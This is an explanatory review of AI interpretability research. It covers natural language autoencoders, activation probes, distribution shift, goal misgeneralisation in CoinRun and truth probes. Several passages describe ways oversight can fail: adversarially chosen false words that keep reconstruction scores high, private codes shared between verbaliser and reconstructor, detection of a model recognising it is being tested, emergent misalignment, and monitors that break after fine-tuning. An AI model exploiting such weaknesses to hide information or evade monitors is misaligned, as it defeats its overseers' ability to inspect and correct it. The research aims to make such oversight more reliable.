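A reconstruction can be accurate even when the explanation behind it contains a false claim. Dingeto tested this by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how far the reconstruction score fell. The original explanations scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims. Stricter and looser thresholds gave 1.6% and 4.2%.

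The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the method misses some claims that do matter. In a separate check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If it missed claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%. The explanations also carried far more information about the activation than the opening of the original text, which scored 0.27. Dingeto's result therefore means that a high score is good evidence for the explanations' overall subject but very weak evidence for any particular detail.

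Changing the wording of whole explanations shows what the score does depend on.

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Hide words such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Hide the content words | 4% |

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, traces the problem to the training task. Training tests whether an explanation is good enough to recover one activation. It never tests which of two explanations of the same activation is true, although someone inspecting the model needs to know this.

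In Denamganaï's experiment, the reconstructor served as the inspector and compared its guesses with the true activation, an advantage no human inspector has. It chose the right explanation over explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one false claim added or substituted, it chose correctly only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from guessing. The experiment also had to assume that the NLA's original explanations were true, which they often are not, so some comparisons may have been between two false explanations. The experiment covers one released NLA, but its result agrees with Dingeto's audit of claims.

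Someone who wanted to deceive an inspector could exploit this weakness. Dingeto took true words in explanations of a small model's activations and replaced each with whichever false word kept the score highest. The score fell about 87% less than it would have with random false words.

### Private codes

An NLA could also score well by giving English words its own meanings. If the verbaliser always wrote "market" when a story was set in a forest, the reconstructor could learn this and recover the activation perfectly, but anyone else would think the story was set in a market.

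Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by paraphrasing explanations, reordering them and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the fall did not grow during training. Denamganaï also found that paraphrasing made very little difference. These changes would probably break a code that depended on unusual wording. But a paraphrase might keep "market" or replace it with "bazaar", which would leave a code about places partly intact. The tests are therefore better at ruling out codes based on spelling or word order than codes based on ordinary words with the wrong meaning.

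Dingeto tested for the latter in very small models trained only on stories built from fixed templates, so the true content was always known. Codes appeared in all five runs of standard training. In the story below, the researcher recorded the activation after the model had read the name, place and object but before it read the activity and the ending.

| Part of the story | True word | Word in the explanation | Fall in score when the word was changed |
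|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The explanation scored 0.94 out of 1, but its only correct word was "Mia", which hardly affected the score. The word "paint" affected the score most, although the model had not yet reached the activity in the text, so the activation could not contain it. "Paint" must have carried information about something else.

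To confirm this, Dingeto gave the explanations to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. The share of words in the coded positions that affected the score fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True words still affected the score, so the new reconstructor was not simply worse at its job, and the drop occurred because the codes worked only for the pair that had developed them.

These models had tiny vocabularies and had never learned ordinary English, so five codes in five runs is weak evidence of how often codes arise in a system like Claude. But the loss itself does not prevent them. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while the FVE continued to rise. They expect that codes would probably appear in large models too with enough training.

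Dingeto's remedy changes the target model instead of the verbaliser. The method, RECAP, adds small classifiers to one of the model's layers during training and rewards the model for keeping chosen information easy for them to detect. In the template stories, new verbalisers then gave this information correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in five runs.

The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the words that the verbaliser reported from the text were really there, compared with 6% without it. The verbaliser still mentioned only 29% of the chosen words that were present. Many false words continued to affect the reconstruction. Probes did much better than the verbaliser. Given one true and one false claim, a newly trained probe would rank the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% without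 RECAP. The effect largely disappeared within a few hundred steps of further training if the researcher removed the classifiers. (Existing probes also go out of date as a model changes, so Dingeto trained new ones for each measurement.)

RECAP requires someone to choose the information in advance and supply correct labels for it. An engineer could use it to make "pedestrian" easy to read, but would first have to decide whether the label covered a woman pushing a bicycle. RECAP cannot reveal a concept the engineer has never thought of. Altering the information in the activation also barely changed the model's behaviour, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information, and therefore whether it counts as a representation.

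### Identifying a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld separate two jobs that a description can do: identifying an internal state and describing what that state does. Their example is an explanation that a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state, and may be all the reconstructor needs. If deleting the second half would leave the reconstruction just as accurate, the score provides no support for it. If replacing it with a false account would bring the reconstruction equally close to the true activation, the score can't be used to determine which account is right.

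Šekrst and Geld compare this with an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature they had labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed this feature and activated one for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". If the "Texas" feature had nothing to do with choosing the state, the swap should not have produced this answer. The label implied a prediction that could have failed, and the test did not depend on anybody's description of the feature. Šekrst and Geld admit that this standard has a weakness, because the features came from a simplified substitute for the original model. The method also takes a lot of work for each prompt.

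Šekrst and Geld agree that the rhyme and reward experiments show a causal connection, because editing an explanation changed what the model did. They don't think this answers their objection, since the researchers learned about the state's role by steering the model and watching its output, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the reward experiment fits several descriptions of the state. It might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency to give certain answers, and all of these could respond to the edit in the same way.

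The objection matters more when researchers use NLAs to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions and more than 5% on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model itself never mentioned a test. The rate rose when they steered the model towards a state associated with testing, and it tended to fall when they rewrote the prompts to look more realistic.

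These results make it likely that the explanations track something real. But a state that represented artificial-looking prompts or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern. "I am being tested" and "this looks like an exam question" apply to nearly the same transcripts, just as the four concepts of a pedestrian fitted the same labels. Testing the model on a transcript where a student pastes a real exam question into a chatbot would help separate the two descriptions, because the question looks like a benchmark but nobody in the transcript is testing the model.

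Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA reports put the identifying and descriptive parts of an explanation in separate fields, and mark a description as a hypothesis until it has passed an intervention test. The reconstructor makes such tests easier, because a researcher can edit a descriptive clause and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the clause. If it does, the researcher can use the difference as a steering vector to test what the clause predicts about the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld also want reports to include the error rate for claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate for the claims they can't. Reporting this rate is prudent, but it may not be a minimum, because a verbaliser could make more errors about a text than about the model's purposes.

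The explanations people most want to test independently are the hardest to test. The explanation for the Russian replies could be checked against the faulty data. If an explanation suggests that a model is hiding a goal, there may be no document to find and no agreed behaviour that would confirm it. An intervention could still show that the state affects particular decisions, but it would take many such tests to justify calling the state a "goal".

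### What a model can put into words

An FVE between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves 20% to 40% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Some of this may be unimportant, but a small share of the variation can have a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a study of which parts of an activation a model can report in words, gives an example.

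Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts with a small change to an activation *h* at one layer. The researchers calculate how this would change the final activations at the same token and all later ones, from which the model chooses its words. They average the result over tokens and 1,000 prompts to obtain a table of numbers *J* for the layer:

*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Researchers can multiply an activation by *J* and then apply the model's usual last step, which turns a final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation would tend to make the model produce, now or later, across many contexts. The calculation also gives each token a direction in the activations. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

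When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "Soccer" ranked highly just before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby direction, it answered "Rugby". They then split each whole-concept vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, yet swapping it brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and even that effect vanished when the researchers kept the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

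A translation that recovered 93% of a concept vector could therefore miss nearly everything that lets the model name the concept. An NLA's FVE weights all variation equally, so we can't tell from it whether the missing part matters.

The remainder is still useful to the model. According to Anthropic's summary, the model can write fluently and recall simple facts without the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the top words from the lens. When they asked what part of speech would come next, "adjective" did appear. The model followed the grammar in both cases, but apparently made the category available for report only when the question required it.

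It is unclear whether an NLA is limited in the same way. The verbaliser receives the whole activation, so it could in principle learn to describe information outside the J-space. But it begins as a copy of the target model and may inherit its limits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to name the trigger, even though other methods can detect it. They don't know whether an NLA would reveal it.

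Bazzani and Mossing provide evidence that NLAs can sometimes reveal more than a model will report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, its answers were more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model failed to use, or withheld, when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 was already much better at judging two of the three properties from the text, so an NLA would have less to add for a stronger model.

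An explanation also covers only one layer. The NLA that missed the scoring programs in the altered Haiku model used activations from a layer too late in the model. Bazzani and Mossing gave the verbaliser activations from many layers, which made it better at naming concepts that appear early in the model.

### Concepts without an English word

Machine concepts are also hard to discover because an NLA can describe what it finds only in English. The Jacobian lens is more restricted because it has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Its basic form therefore cannot name a concept that takes two tokens, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for phrases.

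A verbaliser can write several sentences, so it could describe a concept that has no English word. But its whole description of the activation has to fit into about 500 tokens. If describing an unfamiliar concept takes many tokens and improves the reconstruction only slightly, training will favour leaving it out.

The verbaliser may instead describe the nearest human concepts. For a driving model that groups pedestrians with road signs by their laser reflections, the explanation "a pedestrian, or possibly a road sign" might produce an excellent reconstruction. An engineer would conclude that the model was uncertain about the object, when it had assigned it with high confidence to a category she does not have.

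The measures that keep explanations readable make this more likely. The verbaliser first learns from summaries written in human categories, and the penalty then discourages it from moving far from their style. This protects readers from gibberish but gives the verbaliser little freedom to express something unfamiliar. So if NLA explanations rarely describe strange concepts, that is weak evidence that the model has none.

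One could relax the penalty and let the verbaliser coin new words. Each word would be unintelligible to people at first, even if it stood for a real and useful concept. People would have to work out its meaning from the activations it described, much as the grandmasters worked from chess positions.

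## Testing whether a learned concept holds in new settings

Suppose a verbaliser did coin a word, and people worked out its meaning from a few hundred activations. They would still have to find out whether the word kept that meaning on unfamiliar texts. An engineer whose network has labelled every pedestrian in her footage correctly has the same problem, and she can state it exactly. Let *f* be the human concept, which gives 1 for a pedestrian and 0 for anything else, and let *c* be the concept the network has learned. The two agree on the training cases. She wants to know

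*E*_new(*c*) = the probability that *c*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) for a case *x* drawn from a new setting,

where the new setting might be another country or next year's traffic. *E*_old(*c*) is the same probability for the setting that supplied the training cases. Researchers call a difference between the cases in the two settings a distribution shift.

### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the engineer tests the network on 3,000 independent frames and it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of making no mistakes would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once *p* reaches about 0.1%, so she can rule out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of tests.

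The frames have to be independent, though. If they come from 100 clips of 30 frames each, she has run closer to 100 tests, which rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

The limit also applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose people pushing bicycles appear in one frame out of 10,000 on the home streets, and the network gets every one of them wrong. A random sample of 3,000 frames would have about a 74% chance of including none of these people, and the failure rate at home would be 0.01%, well inside the limit. In a city where they appear in 5% of frames, the same network would fail 500 times as often.

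### A bound with a term that needs new labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error in a new setting:

*E*_new(*c*) ≤ *E*_old(*c*) + ½*D* + *s* + λ

- *E*_old(*c*) is the error rate in the old setting, which the engineer can estimate from her labels.
- *D* measures how different the settings are for this kind of learner. Take any two concepts that the learner could have acquired, and compare how often they disagree with each other in each setting. *D* is twice the largest difference between those two rates.
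- *s* allows for estimating *D* from a limited sample. It equals 4√((2*k* log(2*m*) + log(2/δ)) / *m*), where *m* is the number of unlabelled cases from each setting, *k* is a measure of how flexible the learner is, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails.
- λ is the smallest total error, adding both settings together, that any single concept available to the learner could achieve.

To prove the bound, let *g* be the concept that achieves λ. In the new setting, *c*'s error rate is at most *g*'s error rate plus the rate at which *c* and *g* disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½*D* higher than in the old setting. In the old setting, *c* and *g* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree at most *E*_old(*c*) + *E*_old(*g*) of the time. Adding these up gives the bound, apart from the allowance *s*.

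In the counting example, six kinds of labelled case were consistent with four concepts of a pedestrian, which disagreed only about people pushing bicycles. If such people make up 5% of cases in a new city, some pairs of these concepts disagree 5% of the time there and never in the original city, so ½*D* is 5%. If the human concept is one of the four, λ is 0. With plenty of footage, the network can then be wrong about at most 5% of cases in the new city. No better guarantee is possible, because the network may have learned the concept that excludes everyone pushing a bicycle.

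The engineer can estimate *D* without labels, because she only has to check whether two concepts agree. But λ includes errors in the new setting, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring it usually takes some labels from there. Suppose scooter riders make up 10% of cases in both cities, and people call them pedestrians in the new city but not at home. The footage may look identical in both, so *D* would not reflect the difference in labels. Yet any concept the network could learn would be wrong about scooter riders in one city or the other, so λ would be at least 10%. Ben-David and colleagues assume that λ is small in the cases of interest.

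The allowance *s* is often a problem too. For a probe with 1,000 coefficients, *k* is about 1,000. With a million unlabelled frames from each setting and δ at 5%, *s* is 0.68, so the bound allows for the probe being wrong in about two-thirds of cases even if every other term is zero. The formula is more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for calculating a failure rate.

### Test designs and their blind spots

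Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors use to treat it. A network can learn to detect the drain and then miss patients who have not yet received treatment. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses this example to explain why random held-out cases are a weak test. The held-out X-rays come from the same collection, so many of them show drains too.

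A stricter test holds out a whole setting, such as a city or a hospital. Lee and colleagues compared six methods on a tumour-detection task whose test images came from a hospital that supplied none of the training labels. Accuracy ranged from 67.7% to 90.4%, even though every method could also learn from unlabelled images. But a single hospital provides only one test of whether a network works in other hospitals. If a network passed in ten randomly chosen cities, it could still fail in up to about 26% of cities, by the same calculation used for the 3,000 frames.

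Engineers can also use minimal pairs, two cases that differ in a single respect, such as the same woman on the same road with and without a bicycle. If the network's answer changes, the bicycle is responsible. The IIHS tests of a dummy in different clothing worked much this way. But changing only one thing can be hard. When Dingeto had language models alter single claims in NLA explanations, one model made a valid edit only 68.4% of the time, while another did so 99.3% of the time. The invalid edits mostly rewrote nearby text as well, which inflated the claims' apparent effect on the reconstruction about sevenfold. Minimal pairs also cover only differences that somebody has thought of, so an engineer who has never suspected that her network relies on laser reflections will not test for it.

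Lee and colleagues' own method, DivDis, searches for such differences automatically. Suppose the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. A network could sort them perfectly by animal or by background, and a single labelled image of a cow in a desert would reveal which it was doing. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, or heads, each of which gives its own answer. The training minimises

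(sum of the heads' errors on labelled cases) + *w* × (sum of *I*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of heads),

where *w* is a weight and *I*(*i*, *j*) is the mutual information between the answers of heads *i* and *j* on unlabelled cases from the new setting. Mutual information is zero when one head's answer is no help in predicting the other's. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because a head could give the opposite of another head's answer every time while relying on the same features. An optional third term discourages heads from giving nearly every case the same answer. A person then labels the cases on which the heads differ most, and the method keeps the head that got most of them right.

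Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds, using training data in which every waterbird had water behind it and every land bird had land. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary pair of networks. With four labels from the new setting, it also beat two other methods that used 128. On a dataset of faces, DivDis scored only 55.0%, while an older method reached 81.1% when researchers tuned it using labels for the difficult groups.

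DivDis needs unlabelled cases for which the rival concepts give different labels. If the new images include no cows on sand and no camels on grass, classifying by animal and classifying by background give the same labels, so the images can't be used to separate the two concepts. Two heads also cannot represent four rival concepts, and training may not find the right one.

A flexible probe may learn a concept from its own training labels instead of finding it in the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks* to detect this. In one such task, researchers give every word in a vocabulary a random but fixed label, then train the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The network was never trained on these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must be memorising them. A probe's *selectivity* is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task. High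 selectivity is evidence that the probe is not just memorising, but it doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds or that the probe will work in new settings.

Controls can go wrong as well. Dingeto checked some probes by scoring them on activations that were supposed to come from unrelated documents. The probes scored above chance because adjacent rows in the dataset often came from the same document.

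To find out whether a network uses a representation, researchers can change it and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they swapped "soccer" for "rugby". An engineer could suppress the pattern for "pedestrian" and check whether the car still brakes. She should do this with frames from the new setting, because the network might rely on another pattern there. Even then, her edit may produce an activation unlike any that occurs naturally, and the car's reaction would then be poor evidence of how it normally works.

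### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known early example of a learned goal that failed in a new setting comes from the video game CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent by rewarding it only for reaching a coin. The agent started each level on the left and had to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach the coin, which was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

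They call this *goal misgeneralisation*: the agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. To distinguish it from plain incompetence, they compare two explanations of the agent's path τ:

*p*_agent(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*) and *p*_device(τ) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*).

The first sum covers possible goals *R*, and the second covers fixed rules of behaviour *d* that need not serve any goal. η is the weight given to each in advance. The agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward but its paths are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while the path of an agent that got lost had a probability of 0.07. Langosco and colleagues say that the calculation quickly becomes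 impractical in larger environments.

The agent's behaviour in CoinRun fits more than one mistaken goal, such as moving right or reaching the wall. To tell these two apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the agent's critic, a component that estimated future reward during training, gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the part that chose the agent's actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, so a probe of one could have misled researchers about the other.

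Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Training doesn't have to cover every new case if it includes some in which the rival goals lead to different actions. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks, though. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using the cheese's usual location as a guide until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

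*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that automatically finds training levels, favouring those with high regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the coin has high regret whenever the coin is not at the end of the level, so training keeps returning to such levels. Choosing levels because the agent scores badly is less reliable, since some levels offer little reward to any agent. The method also needs a correct reward for every level it generates, which is much harder to supply for a concept like "honest" than for a coin.

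### Language models

Such a clean test is harder to run on a language model, because nobody can list everything its training texts had in common. The closest parallel may be *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly much more broadly. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses emergent misalignment and goal misgeneralisation as forms of unintended generalisation. It lists harmful advice and exploiting flaws in a scoring system among the narrow areas researchers have used.

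One possible explanation is that the model learns something closer to "be harmful" than to "give bad advice on this subject", since examples of harmful advice on one subject fit both. This is only loosely parallel to CoinRun, where the agent's training rewarded exactly what the designers wanted. These models trained on bad examples, and the surprise was how far the effect spread.

Africa and Holmes's four words for cheating are a more controlled example. The words apparently meant the same thing, but they led to different rates of cheating when the word was missing from the prompt, a setting the training did not cover.

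*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a lemma showing that if a training environment cannot distinguish the intended goal from a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that pursues the different goal in new settings. The lemma applies to agents of any kind, but it shows only that this can happen. How likely it is depends on which goals are simple for the learner.

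### When the usual signs come apart

More training data can correct a concept only if someone knows the right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in another maze where the reward was a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time. This was a failure if the designers wanted it to seek lines but a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things, and nothing in the training favoured either interpretation.

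The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the problem of extending a concept to new settings *concept extrapolation*. *CoinRun* (2023) tests an algorithm for this called ACE. The agent first trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. The paper reports that the agent generalised to the correct goal, unlike an ordinary agent trained on 100,000 levels.

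This result is useful because unlabelled cases are easy to collect. But levels without rewards can only show that the coin and the end of the level are separate things. They contain no evidence about which one the designers cared about, so any algorithm that selects the coin must rely on something else, such as a bias towards objects over locations. That bias would help in CoinRun but hurt in a game where the aim was to reach the exit.

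Asking a person is often the easiest solution. Almost everyone agrees that a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian, even if nobody has labelled such a case, so one question would settle it. This works only if the person answers correctly, and the remote worker for the Waymo car in Austin did not.

Sometimes people have no settled answer. Ben-David and colleagues allow for this by letting *f* take values between 0 and 1. If 40% of people would call someone on an electric scooter a pedestrian, *f* is 0.4 for that case. A concept that excludes scooter riders then has an error of 0.4 on that case, and one that includes them has an error of 0.6. If scooter riders make up 10% of cases, even the best concept has an error rate of at least 4%. This approach treats a disagreement about what the word should mean as noise in the labels, and it favors whichever meaning the majority holds.

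The purpose of the instruction is often a better guide than a vote. A car that has to slow down near pedestrians should probably slow down for scooter riders too, because slowing down unnecessarily would lose only a few seconds. A city that counts pedestrians to decide how wide to make its pavements might reasonably leave them out. The engineer needs only an answer that suits the job. Where the rival concepts would lead to different actions, she can choose the more cautious one without deciding what a pedestrian is.

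Sometimes neither speaking nor staying silent is clearly the safe choice. A bank's customer-service model that has to be "honest" may know something about a joint account that one holder would want to hear and the other would want to keep private. People disagree about whether silence would be dishonest here. If the bank doesn't openly decide what the model should do, whoever labels the training examples will decide for it.

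### Probes that go out of date

A probe can also fail in a familiar setting because the network has changed. Dingeto trained probes on small models that were still learning to predict invented stories. Within 1,500 more steps of model training, the probes' accuracy fell nearly to chance in all three runs.

The information was still there. Dingeto ran the same texts through the earlier and later versions of a model to obtain about 7,000 pairs of activations, then fitted an *affine map*, which multiplies an activation by a table of numbers and adds a constant list:

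*a*_old ≈ *A* *a*_new + *b*.

With the map applied to the new activations, the old probes worked as well as before. The map needed no labels and succeeded in all nine cases, including pairs of models trained separately from different random starting weights. Rotating the activations alone recovered only about half of the lost performance, so the later models had also stretched or skewed the patterns.

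Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four properties of a prompt on two ordinary language models, with 2 billion and 7 billion weights. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and tested whether the probes still worked. Updates that only stored the weights less precisely, to save memory, sharply reduced a probe's performance in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

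A probe's score here is the chance that it ranks a random prompt with the property above a random prompt without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A sharp drop means a fall of at least 0.05. The table combines all the updates.

| Property | Median score before | Sharp drops | Score below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains personal information | 0.85 | 57% | 28% |
| Harmful request | 0.95 | 36% | 4% |
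| High stakes | 0.98 | 21% | 4% |
| Unsafe request, as opposed to a safe one that resembles it | 0.99 | 8% | 0% |

New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance, which suggests that fine-tuning had moved the patterns rather than erased them. Duan then tried Dingeto's kind of repair on 216 combinations of probe and update, and it fixed all 111 that needed fixing. Recovering half of the loss counted as a fix, which is a lenient standard, but the repairs typically recovered much more. For example, scores for personal information returned to between 0.85 and 0.86.

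This sort of repair does not work if training has removed the information. When Dingeto trained models to make their activations resemble an NLA's reconstructions of those activations, newly trained probes failed too, and a map could not recover the missing information.

A successful repair also restores the old probe's flaws. If the probe responded only to people on crosswalks, it will do so again. Fitting the map takes no labels, but Duan needed labelled prompts to confirm that the repaired probes worked. An engineer who fits a map on her usual footage and checks it on more of the same would learn that the probe works again on familiar streets. If fine-tuning had also changed how the network processes images of people pushing bicycles, and the footage showed none, neither the map nor the check would reveal that change.

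## Whether representations of truth transfer to new settings

Truth is a good concept for studying transfer in detail, because people disagree much less about whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true than about how to label scooter riders. A reliable detector of false statements would also be useful, because it would catch a system that misleads people. But a detector trained on human labels may learn what people believe instead of what is true. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation.

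### A diamond and a camera

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI system that guards a diamond. A network called the predictor takes the camera's current view and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted videos and approve the plans that look safe. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing the diamond after it is gone. To predict this video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The researchers wanted to train a second component, the reporter, to use the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

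People can supply the answers for simple plans that they understand. At least two reporters would reproduce all of these answers:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, this reporter finds the diamond's position and answers "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag".
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

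The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the video would fool a person. An engineer can find out which concept of a pedestrian her network has learned by labelling an image of a woman with a bicycle, but people would mislabel the cases that distinguish these two reporters. Mistakes in the training labels also favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them and the direct translator does not.

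### Three ways to build a truth probe

A truth probe is a very simple reporter that handles one question, whether a statement is true. A language model reads the statement, and the probe turns the activation at its last token into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *a*)

Here *a* is the activation minus the average activation, *w* is a list of coefficients, and σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1. The usual way to find *w* is logistic regression, which adjusts the coefficients until the probabilities fit a set of labelled statements.

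Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler method. They took the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, as for a steering vector:

*w* = μ_true − μ_false

Their reason was that logistic regression can find a good dividing line without finding the pattern for truth. If the statements also vary in another feature whose pattern overlaps with the one for truth, logistic regression tilts *w* to avoid interference from that feature. This improves the classification but moves *w* away from the truth pattern.

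Marks and Tegmark tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. In the models with 13 billion and 70 billion weights, probes trained on comparisons between numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. They then added *w* to the activations for false statements and measured how far this moved the model towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant the model was as confident as it was about true statements. In the 13-billion-weight model, a difference of means taken from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85, while logistic regression on the same statements scored 0.33. Both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so this difference could not be predicted from their accuracy.

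A true statement is often also a likely piece of text, so a probe might detect likelihood instead. Negated statements help to separate the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-weight model rated "France" the most probable country, which makes the statement false. Probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of this kind, so their truth probes must have found something more than likelihood. (They could not explain why adding the difference of means for likely text still scored 0.70 in the 13-billion-weight model.)

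Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid human labels altogether. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a question and writes it out twice, once with the answer "Yes" (*x*⁺) and once with "No" (*x*⁻). It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and likewise for "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect which word comes last. It then trains the probe to minimise the average of

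[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to output 0.5 every time. The second term prevents this because it is small only when at least one probability is close to 0. If *p*(*x*⁺) is 0.9 and *p*(*x*⁻) is 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. If both probabilities are 0.5, the terms are 0 and 0.25. If both are 0, the terms are 1 and 0.

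The probe's final output is the average of *p*(*x*⁺) and 1 − *p*(*x*⁻). Swapping true and false throughout would not change the loss, so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which makes 50% the lowest possible accuracy.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model's activations still carried information about the right answers when its output had become less accurate.

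### Probes that fail on "not"

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) showed that such probes can fail on simple negations. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights, using statements about animals, cities, inventions and other subjects. On scientific facts, which were not in the training data, the probes' accuracy was between 81% and 83%, depending on the layer. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only between 53% and 60%.

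CCS did no better on simple statements and their negations. Its loss was close to zero, but its accuracy stayed between 50% and 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave statements without a negation an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect "not", even though subtracting the averages was supposed to hide the difference in wording.

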